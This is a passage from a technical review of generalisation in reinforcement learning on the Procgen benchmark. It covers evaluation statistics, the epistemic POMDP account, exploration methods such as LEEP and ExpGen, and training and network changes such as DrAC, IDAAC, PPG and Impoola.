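The interquartile mean and the bootstrap both have limitations on a suite like Procgen. If an agent fails completely in four of the 16 games, the interquartile mean discards all 40 of those runs because they are the lowest-scoring quarter. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which would show these failures. The bootstrap always resamples the same 16 games, so its interval doesn't measure uncertainty about how a method would do on a seventeenth game.

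Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed six methods on Procgen, using 10 easy-mode runs per game. Recent papers had reported scores relative to PPO's, which lets a few games dominate the mean. For example, a new method gets 200% for scoring 1.0 in a game where PPO scores 0.5, but only 110% for scoring 22 where PPO scores 20. Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalising scores with the fixed minimum and maximum constants instead.

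They also calculated how often a method beats the one it supposedly improved on when one run of each is compared on a randomly chosen game. At 50%, the two methods are equally likely to win. Several published improvements scored only 50 to 70%, and one method had just a 40 to 50% chance of beating Prioritized Level Replay. This measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a method that wins narrowly in most games can outrank one that wins by a lot in a few. Still, these results suggest that small differences in a Procgen ranking deserve little weight, particularly when they rest on three runs.

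### What a seed doesn't control

Kirk and colleagues object that a purely seed-based suite lets an experimenter meaningfully vary only the number of training levels, a limitation that more runs can't fix. In Leaper, Procgen's version of Frogger, a researcher can't set the number of traffic lanes, or change the artwork while keeping the layout. When an agent fails on a new level, the cause may be an unfamiliar background, layout or pattern of traffic, and the researcher can't tell which from the score.

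*KAGE-Bench* (2026) raises a similar objection, that Procgen's gaps mix changes in appearance with changes in scene layout, so its scores alone can't isolate the effect of a particular visual change. KAGE-Bench has 34 pairs of training and test conditions that differ only in specific visual features, with the same rules and rewards. Some kinds of visual change reliably and severely reduced a standard PPO agent's performance.

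Procgen's variety partly answers the objection. If a benchmark changed only the background colours, a researcher could do well on it by training agents to ignore colour, and those agents might be no better at handling new layouts. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately gave their generators as much freedom as possible, so an agent has to cope with many kinds of variation at once, and a trick that handles only one of them should gain less. However, researchers can still tune a method to these 16 games.

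Kirk and colleagues accept that suites like Procgen test a "general" form of generalisation, and that generators are often the only good way to produce enough variety, but they argue that the results don't help a researcher work on a specific weakness. Broad random tests are better for checking whether a method helps overall, and controlled tests for finding out why. They recommend environments that combine the two, with a generator filling in whatever the experimenter doesn't specify.

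### Three later suites

C-Procgen is the most direct answer to this criticism. Tan and colleagues rewrote the code of the original games to expose more than 200 settings that the generators already had but researchers could not access, such as the number of sections in a course, how much of the map the agent sees and how well it can jump. Researchers can change the settings between episodes and record which ones each episode used, though each step takes about 10% more computing time. C-Procgen has no standard test, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that studies with different settings will be hard to compare. Procgen's fixed protocols avoid this problem.

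*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-dimensional survival game in which researchers can control each source of variation separately. Its 20 tasks share the same controls, physics and reward, which is the change in the agent's energy, and differ only in their worlds. The "climb" generator, for example, puts food where the agent has to climb to reach it. Sixteen tasks need one basic skill each, and the other four combine several. An agent can train on the basic tasks and then face the combinations for the first time in testing, which is harder than playing new levels of a familiar task but easier than learning a game with new rules.

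Avalon also has clearer reference points than Procgen. Random play scores 0 and average human play scores 1, with the human average taken from 215 hours of play by 32 people on the same 1,000 test worlds. After 50 million steps on the basic tasks, the best of three algorithms averaged 0.25 on those tasks and 0.03 on the combined ones. Ten times more training raised these scores only to 0.27 and 0.04. Comparisons with the human average need some care, because the players had two practice levels per task and a lifetime of climbing and throwing, while the agents started with no experience.

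The most recent of the three suites makes it much easier to build new games. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each game as a single JavaScript file from a short description. They rebuilt all 16 Procgen games and eight Atari games this way. An automatic check plays the same random actions in two copies of a game to confirm that both produce identical images. The researchers can then ask in ordinary language for variants that they could not make by changing the seed alone. One variant of Breakout has three balls and smaller bricks, one of Q*bert has a far larger map, and one of Frostbite moves the action from the Arctic to a jungle without changing the rules.

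Fourteen of the 16 rebuilt Procgen games run faster than the originals. On a machine with four current GPUs, PPO with the larger standard network processes about 68,000 steps a second, so 200 million steps would take roughly 50 minutes. At that speed, more research groups could realistically do ten or more runs per game.

People can play the same files in a web browser. Truong and colleagues had 20 people play eight games for 100 seconds each, on identical levels. At least one of two training algorithms reached the human average in six games, though in CoinRun this took 81 million steps. Neither reached it in CaveFlyer or in a remake of the platform game VVVVVV.

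So far, though, Truong and colleagues have mainly shown that agents can learn these games. Their agents trained on a new level in every episode, and the final test used only eight held-out seeds per game, so the results don't show what happens with a limited training set. They also trained separate agents on the original games and on the variants, so we don't know whether an agent trained on the Arctic version of Frostbite could play the jungle version. The rebuilt games are not exact copies, so their scores can't be used in place of Procgen's.

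## Why is generalisation harder in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning?

Benchmarks such as Procgen show how badly agents do on new levels, but not why. Image classifiers also train on a limited set of examples and make mistakes on new ones, but Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has an additional problem. An agent trained on few levels can't be sure how the game works on others, and the best way to act under that uncertainty may differ from the best way to act on any level it has practised. A rival explanation is that the agent's network comes to rely on irrelevant details of the picture. Both explanations have evidence behind them and seem to matter in different games.

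### The robot zookeeper

Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. During training, the robot visits the same zoos repeatedly and can learn to read their maps perfectly. Using the map would then work every time, so training favours it over looking through the windows.

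In a new zoo, the robot has to read a map it has never seen. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, it finds the otters in 80 out of 100 new zoos, whereas it would find them in 95 by looking through the windows. The map is the worse choice whenever the robot's accuracy on new maps is below 95%. The robot can't learn this from its training rewards, because it reads every training map correctly. With more training zoos, its accuracy on new maps might rise above 95%, making the map the better choice in new zoos too.

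A robot that could estimate how reliable its reading was could use the map when it was more than 95% confident and the windows otherwise. It would do at least as well as a robot that always used one method. But ordinary training gives it no incentive to learn when its reading is likely to be wrong.

The map contains everything the robot needs, so the problem is technically fully observed. But a robot that can't read the map reliably is not much better off than one with an incomplete map. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability.

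### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see everything that determines the effects of its actions, as when a card player can't see the other hands. Ghosh and colleagues show that acting well on new levels amounts to solving a particular POMDP.

Let *M* be a complete game, with all its levels. A prior distribution *P(M)* assigns a probability to every game that might be the real one. Training provides evidence *D* about the effects and rewards of actions on the training levels, and combining this evidence with the prior gives a posterior distribution *P(M | D)*. Many possible games agree on the training levels but differ elsewhere, so a small training set leaves the posterior spread over many of them.

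In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw of a game *M* from this posterior, and *M* stays the same until the episode ends. The agent sees the current state of play but not which game it is in. This uncertainty is called "epistemic" because the random draw only represents what the agent doesn't know, while the real game never changes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) emphasises this difference from meta-reinforcement learning, where the agent actually faces a variety of tasks.

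Write J_M(π) for the expected return of a policy π in game *M*, and J_po(π) for its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. Proposition 5.1 of the paper is

J_po(π) = E_{M∼P(M)} [ J_M(π) | D ].

A policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, given what the agent has learned about the game in training. The two are equal because both are the average of J_M(π) over the same posterior. The best policy for the POMDP therefore also has the highest expected return at test time.

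The proposition assumes that the real game was drawn from *P(M)*. This is a strong assumption, because nobody has such a prior for CoinRun or Maze, or could easily list the games it should cover. If the prior is wrong, the proposition gives no limit on how badly the policy that is optimal under it might do. For example, a robot whose prior overstates how well it reads maps would still follow the map. Even with a correct prior, the result concerns an average over possible games and guarantees nothing about the one the agent faces. It is more useful for describing how a good agent would behave than for building one.

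### An agent that repeats its wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to ordinary image classification, using FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. In each episode the agent sees one picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong guess loses a point and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses. The researchers trained DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration, they first filled its store of experience with every possible guess for every training picture.

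DQN learned a single best action for each picture, so on a new picture it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Two other agents matched DQN on the training pictures and did better on new ones. One copied DQN's first guess and then guessed at random. The other used a separate classifier to rank the labels and worked down the list.

Suppose, for illustration, that all three agents identify the clothing correctly on the first guess for 90% of new pictures. DQN loses 20 points on each of the others because it repeats its wrong guess, an average loss of 2 points per picture. The agent that switches to random guesses loses about 9 points on each failure, or 0.9 on average. The agent that works down the list makes at most nine wrong guesses and often only one, so its average loss is between 0.1 and 0.9.

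A normal classifier gets one guess per picture, so its best answer is the most probable label, however unsure it is. When an agent gets several guesses, its best next action also depends on how uncertain it is. The best policy generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which game the agent is in.

The best policy for an agent without a memory is generally partly random. In the guessing task, the agent should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is right. If one label has a 90% chance of being right and another has a 10% chance, it should pick them 75% and 25% of the time, which gives an average of 0.6 wrong guesses. Always picking the likelier label gives an average of 2 under the 20-guess limit, and an agent with a memory averages 0.1. This may help explain why some of Keshari's Procgen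 agents did much worse when they always took their most probable action.

However, randomness has to come in the right places. A maze might have ten successive left-or-right choices, with the exit equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. A good memoryless agent picks its first turn at random and then keeps going the same way, so it finds the exit on half of its attempts. If it takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later choice, its success rate falls to about 19%. An agent that chooses at random throughout succeeds, on average, once in 1,024 attempts. PPO usually includes a bonus for random behaviour, but the bonus does not depend on where the agent is uncertain.

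Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be the best one in nearly every possible game and still do worse than random play. For example, an action might earn 1 point per step in 99% of games and lose 200 in the rest. Always taking it loses 1.01 points per step on average. An agent that chooses at random between this action and a harmless one loses only half as much. This result depends on unequal stakes, so it could also arise in a single decision. The guessing experiment is better evidence that acting repeatedly makes generalisation harder.

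The guessing task also penalises repeated mistakes as heavily as possible while leaving the agent free to recover from them. In many games, the agent can't recover. A CoinRun character dies when it runs into an obstacle, for example, so the agent has no chance to try something else. The theory should matter most in games like Maze, where a wrong turn mainly wastes time.

### LEEP

Computing a posterior over whole games is impractical when the agent sees only images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on slightly different data. Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), draws four overlapping random samples from the training levels and trains a PPO policy on each. The agent then acts on a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any member gives to an action and rescales the results so that they add up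 to one:

π(a | s) = max_i π_i(a | s) / Σ_a′ max_i π_i(a′ | s).

Suppose three members give "left" a probability of 90% and "right" 10%, while the fourth gives the reverse. The combined policy uses the highest probability any member gives each action. This is 90% for both, so it picks each half the time, whereas a simple average would pick left 70% of the time. The agent therefore tries both directions even if only one member disagrees, but acts decisively where all four agree. During training, a penalty discourages each member from differing too much from the combined policy.

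The researchers chose four Procgen games in which agents were known to generalise badly, and trained on 200 easy levels with five runs per game. LEEP beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided this decline. In Maze, both the penalty and the unusual way of combining policies contributed to the gain.

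LEEP did much worse on the full suite. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran it on all 16 games with the original code. After 25 million steps it scored higher than PPO in three games and lower in 13, though a few of those differences are small. In StarPilot it scored 3.2 on new levels, against PPO's 24.9, and in Miner 1.1 against 7.8. It scored just as poorly on the training levels of these two games, so it had failed to learn the games themselves. Doubling the training didn't help in Miner. These failures are stronger evidence against LEEP than against the theory, since Ghosh and colleagues themselves describe the method as a crude approximation. Still, the theory has direct support in only a few games.

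### Exploring at test time

LEEP moves more or less at random when its members disagree, so it searches mazes slowly. Zisselman and colleagues replaced the random moves with a policy trained to explore. Their method, ExpGen, rewards one network only for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the episode. Separately, it trains ten ordinary agents to score points. At test time, ExpGen follows the ordinary agents when enough of them choose the same action. Otherwise it lets the exploring network act for a few steps and then checks again.

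This works because exploring generalises much better than reaching the goal. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring network's score on its own objective was 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes. For an agent trained to reach the goal, the drop was 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the route to a particular goal is easier to memorise than how to visit the whole maze.

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 56% for PPO and 66% for LEEP. In Heist it succeeded on 74% of new levels, compared with 24% for PPO. A further test in Maze changed only what the agent did when the ensemble's members disagreed. The agent scored 6.2 out of 10 with random moves and 8.2 with the exploring network, while PPO scored 5.6. Most of ExpGen's advantage over PPO therefore came from better behaviour under uncertainty. This is the clearest support for Ghosh and colleagues' account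 in a Procgen game.

However, ExpGen needs eleven networks, and Zisselman and colleagues set the required level of agreement separately for each game. Exploration is also dangerous wherever a wrong move can't be undone, so they suggest adding a check that would block actions likely to end badly.

### Exploring during training

Exploration during training can also help at test time. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach another. In the test, it starts in a third corner, with the same goal. The agent keeps a table with a separate entry for every square and action, so it has no neural network that could misread an image.

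One version of the agent occasionally took a random action, while another favoured actions it had seldom tried. Both quickly learned the best route in training. When they started from the new corner, the first did badly and its results varied widely between runs. The second reliably found the best route because it had visited more of the grid, including squares it didn't need in training.

An agent trained in one maze could have visited a new starting position in that maze during training, but it could not have visited a maze with different walls. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) formalise this distinction in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions on the training levels has a non-zero chance of leading to it, and unreachable otherwise. An agent that has learned the best action in every reachable state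 will also play perfectly on any test that starts in one, even if it has memorised everything. Testing whether its skill extends to situations it could never have practised therefore requires unreachable states. Procgen's test levels are so varied that Weltevrede's group treats all of them as unreachable.

Weltevrede and colleagues then tested both kinds of state in a small world of four connected rooms. They trained DQN on 40 starting states and varied how long it kept taking random actions. The reachable test changed only the agent's starting position and direction, while the unreachable test also moved the doorways. Longer exploration improved results on both tests and hardly affected the training score. They attribute the gain on the unreachable test to better internal representations, meaning that varied experience helped the network pick out the features that matter.

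*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how an agent could learn a rule that fails outside its training levels. It uses a cross-shaped grid with four training levels, each with its own starting position and background colour. On the shortest routes, the agent can choose the right move from the colour alone, so it can learn a rule such as "on this colour, go down". The paper's method, also called Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, and the main agent learns from wherever those steps end. The agent then has to make different moves on the same colour, so the false rule stops working. Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO often failed when the background had a new colour, and PPO with Explore-Go did significantly better.

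On Procgen the benefit mostly disappeared. With five runs per game, Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 games, perhaps helped in three and perhaps hurt in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent was too weak to reach interesting new positions. The exploratory steps also take up some of the allotted training steps without teaching the main agent anything. A later version, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), reports gains with several algorithms on other benchmarks, including the first-person game ViZDoom. In its experiments, adding random experience to DQN's training data slightly improved results on new levels but made DQN's estimates of future reward less accurate. Explore-Go kept these estimates accurate and generalised better, though the experiments don't fully isolate the reason.

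Jiang and colleagues got much better results on Procgen with their own method, EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble). It uses several predictors, each of which estimates the whole range of returns that could follow an action. Disagreement between predictors indicates that the agent lacks experience, whereas a wide range that they all agree on indicates chance, or uncertainty about which level the agent is in. During training, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

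Q(s, a) + φ σ_epi(s, a),

where *Q* is the expected return, σ_epi measures the disagreement, and φ sets how strongly the agent prefers unfamiliar actions. Parallel copies of the agent use different values of φ, so some keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy.

EDE's interquartile mean on new Procgen levels was more than twice that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it extends. Two methods that explored according to total uncertainty did worse than plain DQN, so the kind of uncertainty also mattered. But better exploration can also help an agent learn its training levels, so a higher test score doesn't by itself show that the agent generalises better. In Crafter, a survival game, EDE scored 11.7% and a comparable agent with ordinary exploration scored 4.3%. This result has the same problem, because Crafter generates a new world for every episode and has no fixed training set.

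ExpGen tests Ghosh and colleagues' theory more directly than EDE or Explore-Go does. EDE and Explore-Go both give the agent broader experience in training, and at test time the agent follows its learned policy. In the coloured grid, exploration helped by removing a misleading visual cue, as the rival explanation would predict.

### Irrelevant visual features

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found such cues in the *Sonic* benchmark of Nichol and colleagues. They mapped which parts of the screen most affected an agent's decisions, and found that these included the timer, the scoreboard and background objects such as clouds. These change steadily as the character runs to the right, so they track progress well on a familiar level but are poor guides on others. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target reward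 in training. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Scores typically varied by about 40 between runs. The gains were modest, but the clouds and textures were still visible.

Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting and study it in tasks where nothing but the observation changes between levels. If *s* is the true state of the game, the agent on level θ sees

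φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

When the rules and rewards are the same on every level, any generalisation gap must come from what the agent sees. Each observation combines useful features, which are the same on every level, with irrelevant ones that differ between levels. With few training levels, many policies do equally well in training, and some of them depend on the irrelevant features. In a simple control problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features.

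### Telling the two explanations apart

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both overfitting to a partly explored game and overfitting to misleading signals as possible causes. The two can overlap, because an agent that can't tell whether the scoreboard matters is also unsure which game it is in, and the epistemic POMDP covers this uncertainty too. But they suggest different remedies, either a network that ignores the scoreboard or a policy that still performs well when the network is wrong.

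Song and colleagues showed that irrelevant features are enough to cause overfitting. Zisselman and colleagues tested whether an agent would also overfit without visual cues. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes with fixed colours, where it could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones, apparently because it used its first few moves to identify the maze and then followed a memorised route. So an agent can overfit badly even without irrelevant details to mislead it. However, hiding the walls also removed information the agent needed to plan a route, so the experiment doesn't show how much irrelevant details contribute to overfitting in the normal version of Maze.

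The most informative evidence comes from comparing remedies across games. IDAAC is a training method that, among other things, discourages the network from using irrelevant features. Zisselman and colleagues report these average scores on new levels, after training on 200:

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen | ExpGen built on IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
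| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |

IDAAC makes no difference in Maze, where ExpGen helps a great deal. In Plunder, IDAAC triples PPO's score and ExpGen doesn't help. Combining the two methods works well in all four games. We would expect these results if uncertainty about the route were the main problem in Maze and Heist, and irrelevant features the main problem in BigFish and Plunder. The evidence isn't conclusive, because IDAAC also changes how the agent learns to predict its future rewards, and learning this prediction can itself cause memorisation. IDAAC also raised BigFish scores on the training levels, from 8.9 to 21.8, so part of its advantage there is simply better learning.

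A cleaner experiment, which none of the studies described here ran, would vary the walls and artwork of a maze independently. Researchers would train agents on one set of mazes, then test them on familiar walls with new artwork, new walls with familiar artwork, and new versions of both, each with and without exploration at test time. If agents fail because they rely on irrelevant features, new artwork alone would cause most of the drop in performance. If Ghosh and colleagues are right about Maze, new walls would cause most of the drop, and exploration would recover much of it.

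## Which training methods and networks do better on unseen levels?

Researchers have raised scores on new levels by adding randomness to training, altering the images an agent sees, changing how it learns to predict reward, and redesigning its network. An agent can score higher on new levels because it has learned the game better overall, in which case its training score rises too, or because its score drops less between training levels and new ones. Most successful methods seem to achieve some of both.

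### Regularisation in CoinRun

Regularisation methods stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tried several standard ones in CoinRun, always with 500 training levels. Without regularisation, the IMPALA network scored about 99 on the training levels and 80 on new ones.

A weight penalty, which discourages large weights in the network, clearly narrowed the gap between scores on training levels and new levels. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training, narrowed it less. Covering random rectangles of each image with random colours also raised scores on new levels, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch of images.

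Two ways of adding randomness worked about equally well, and each helped more than any of the other measures. In one set of runs, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with a weight penalty, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But the dropout agents also trained for 512 million steps and gained less, so extra training probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Random moves may help by pushing the agent off a memorised route, so that it has to react to what it sees. They don't help in every case, since sticky actions had done little for Zhang and colleagues' maze agents, and Cobbe and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in games that are already unpredictable.

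Combining the masked rectangles, batch normalisation and the weight penalty worked only slightly better than using just one. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that all three address much the same weakness. They had little success combining randomness with the other measures and couldn't explain why.

### Altering the images

Covering parts of an image is a kind of data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by changing existing ones. Augmentation is common in image classification, where a cropped photograph of a cat still shows a cat. In a game, changing the image can change which action is correct. If a CoinRun image is flipped horizontally, the coin is to the left, and an agent that has learned to run right will run away from it.

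Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a second problem, which can arise even when the right action stays the same. PPO learns from experience that a slightly older version of the policy collected. To correct for this, it uses the ratio

π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

where π_old is the policy that collected the experience and π_θ is the one in training. Before the first update the two are identical, so the ratio is 1. An earlier method called RAD puts an altered image f(s) into the top of the ratio but leaves the original image in the bottom:

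π_θ(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s).

Suppose the network gives "jump" a probability of 60% on the original image and 15% on a greyscale copy. The ratio is then 0.25 even though the network hasn't changed, so PPO updates the network as if the policy had become much less likely to jump. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, RAD did much worse than plain PPO when it used greyscale images or random filters.

Raileanu and colleagues' method, DrAC, uses only the original images in the main PPO update. The altered images appear in two extra penalties:

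G_π = KL[π_θ(a | s) ‖ π_θ(a | f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))².

The penalty G_π measures how much the action probabilities differ between the two images, and G_V measures how much V, the network's estimate of future reward, differs between them. Training maximises J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V), where J_PPO is the usual objective and α sets the strength of the penalties. In the example, G_π pushes the 15% probability towards 60% without distorting the ratio.

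The best alteration varies between games and is hard to guess. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but changing the colours worked best in Ninja and random filters worked best in Jumper. Cropping was best in half of the 16 games. A version called UCB-DrAC therefore chooses among eight alterations during training, favouring those that have recently led to high returns and giving a bonus to those it has seldom tried. Its average score on new levels was 40% above PPO's, compared with 3% for picking alterations at random. The median gain across games was 18.5%, so a few games account for much of the average gain.

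Training an agent to ignore unfamiliar colours may not help it with unfamiliar layouts. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed most training images through a filter with random weights, redrawn at every training iteration. They trained agents on one CoinRun level and then changed only its background. Plain PPO succeeded 35% of the time, and dropout, batch normalisation and a weight penalty did no better. The random filters raised the success rate to 78%. On a larger CoinRun test with unfamiliar backgrounds and objects, agents trained with the filters succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for agents trained on images with rectangles masked out.

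Yet when Raileanu and colleagues ran the same method on the standard Procgen test, it scored 22% below PPO on new levels. It also scored 12% below on the training levels, so it had made the games harder to learn. This may be because colour sometimes carries information the agent needs.

### How predicting reward can encourage memorisation

A PPO network normally chooses actions and estimates the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. Training uses these estimates to calculate the advantage of an action, which is how much better it turned out than the agent's usual behaviour would have. In games with images, the two tasks usually share most of the network.

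Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sharing a network between the policy and the value function causes overfitting, because predicting value can require level-specific information that choosing an action doesn't. Their example is a pair of levels in Ninja, where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that always lies to the right. The opening screens have the same arrangement of objects, but one background is black and the other blue. A PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 0.1%, the opening screens are worth about 9.76 and 9.51 points.

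The short level and the long level have the same best first move but different values. Their opening screens differ only in appearance, so the network can predict both values accurately only by recognising the level. It might learn to predict a higher value for black backgrounds than for blue ones. If the policy uses the same features, it may respond to the background too.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in Ninja. The values predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost steadily over an episode, as they would if they tracked the number of steps remaining. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't follow this pattern. They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game and found that agents trained on more levels predicted value less accurately but played new levels better. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because adding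 levels could make values harder to predict and independently improve the agent's play.

With two separate networks, the policy network learns poorly. Rewards provide a sparse, noisy signal about which actions to take, and learning to predict value normally helps the network interpret the image. Raileanu and Fergus's first method, DAAC, therefore trains the policy network to predict the advantage of each action as well, while a separate network predicts value. Moving right has much the same advantage whether the goal is 24 or 50 steps away, so predicting advantage depends less on identifying the level than predicting value does.

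Their second method, IDAAC, did well in BigFish and Plunder in the comparison with ExpGen. It adds a small network, the discriminator, that receives the policy network's features for two images from the same episode and is trained to predict which image came first. The policy network is trained to produce features that don't allow the discriminator to predict the order. Such features can't show how far through the level the agent is, which makes them less specific to that level.

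In tests on four games, DAAC beat a version with separate networks whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage. It also beat a single shared network that predicted both value and advantage. So separating the networks and predicting advantage both seem to matter, though Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theory of why predicting advantage helps.

### Training policy and value in phases

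*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduces PPG, a method that lets the policy network benefit from learning to predict value without training it on both tasks at once. PPG alternates between two phases. The policy phase trains separate policy and value networks as in PPO. After several of these updates, the auxiliary phase trains the policy network to predict value through an extra output. This improves the network's internal features, while a penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were.

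Separate phases also let the policy and the value predictions train on the same experience a different number of times. One pass over each batch of experience was usually enough for the policy, while extra passes in the auxiliary phase kept helping up to about six. Ordinary PPO worked best with three passes for both, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that it needs the extra passes only for the value predictions.

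PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. These experiments trained on the full range of levels, so they measured learning speed, not the generalisation gap. A single-network version, which stops value training from changing the shared layers during the policy phase, did almost as well as two networks. Prioritized Level Replay, a method for choosing training levels, improves PPO, but *Syllabus* (2024) found that it added nothing to PPG on ten games.

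PPG trains the policy network to predict value, which Raileanu and Fergus consider harmful. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) suggest that the problem may be how the value predictions are learned. They measured whether an update that improved the prediction for one state also improved it for others. This happened less as the number of training levels grew to 200, which suggests that the network was learning states one by one. Penalising large value estimates improved average scores on both training and new levels, but later in training it kept the estimates too low.

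Moon and colleagues' method, DCPG, uses one shared network and updates its value predictions less often than its policy, using more experience for each update. The predictions therefore lag behind the policy and start out too low, but they catch up as training continues. Moon and colleagues found less sign of memorisation than with PPG and report better scores on new Procgen levels. If they are right, a shared network can generalise well as long as it doesn't learn value from small batches of recent experience.

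### Better learning and smaller gaps

Raileanu and Fergus compared several of these methods using 200 easy levels per game, 25 million steps and ten runs. The table gives average scores as a percentage of PPO's.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

PPG has the highest score on training levels, although the paper's text says DAAC and IDAAC lead on both training and new levels. IDAAC scores highest on new levels, but its lead over DAAC is well within the variation between runs. Most of IDAAC's gain over PPO therefore comes from the changes it shares with DAAC, and the discriminator adds little on average.

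Subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the gap between training and new levels, because each column is a percentage of a different PPO score. If PPO scored 10 on a game's training levels and 6 on new ones, its gap would be 4. At the table's average percentages, IDAAC would score 13.2 and 9.8, a gap of 3.4, and PPG would score 14.5 and 9.1, a gap of 5.4. In this example, PPG's whole gain on new levels comes from learning the game better. Most of IDAAC's could too, since it gains 3.8 points on new levels and 3.2 on training levels.

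Whether IDAAC has a wider gap than PPO depends on the starting scores. It would if PPO scored only 4 on new levels. In either case, IDAAC improves new-level scores proportionally more than training scores, while PPG improves both by similar proportions. This supports Raileanu and Fergus's claim that value features help an agent learn its training levels but carry over less well to new ones.

### Larger networks and average pooling

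Changing the network can matter as much as changing the training method. The older of the two standard designs, the Nature network, has three layers of image filters and is named after the journal that published DQN. The newer one, IMPALA, has 15 layers, with shortcuts that carry signals past some of them.

With only 100 CoinRun training levels, both networks solved about 67% of new levels. With 500, IMPALA was about ten points ahead on new levels but only one point ahead on training levels, so nearly all of its advantage came from a smaller gap between training and new levels. With unlimited levels, overfitting was no longer an issue and IMPALA still led by 98% to 90%, so it was also better at learning the game. Cobbe and colleagues got even better results from a version with more layers and twice as many filters per layer, but found diminishing returns beyond that.

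Cobbe and colleagues tested the IMPALA network on Procgen at its normal width and with two and four times as many filters per layer. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. Wider networks learned faster on the full range of levels and scored higher on new levels after training on 500 levels, though some games benefited much more than others. The Nature network almost completely failed to learn. The researchers suggest that small networks struggle with the variety of Procgen's levels. If so, wider networks score higher on new levels largely because they learn better.

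Most of the weights added by widening an IMPALA network are in one layer. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) noticed this in *Impoola* through a programming mistake. They meant to remove weights throughout the network but removed them only from that layer, and the agent still played well with a tiny fraction of the layer's weights left.

The layer comes directly after the image filters, which in the standard network turn a 64-by-64 image into an 8-by-8 grid with 32 features at each position. IMPALA flattens this grid into a list of 2,048 numbers and connects each of them to 256 units. This takes about 524,000 weights, or 84% of the network's total. Impoola instead averages each feature over the whole grid, a step called global average pooling. This leaves 32 numbers, so the layer needs only about 8,000 weights.

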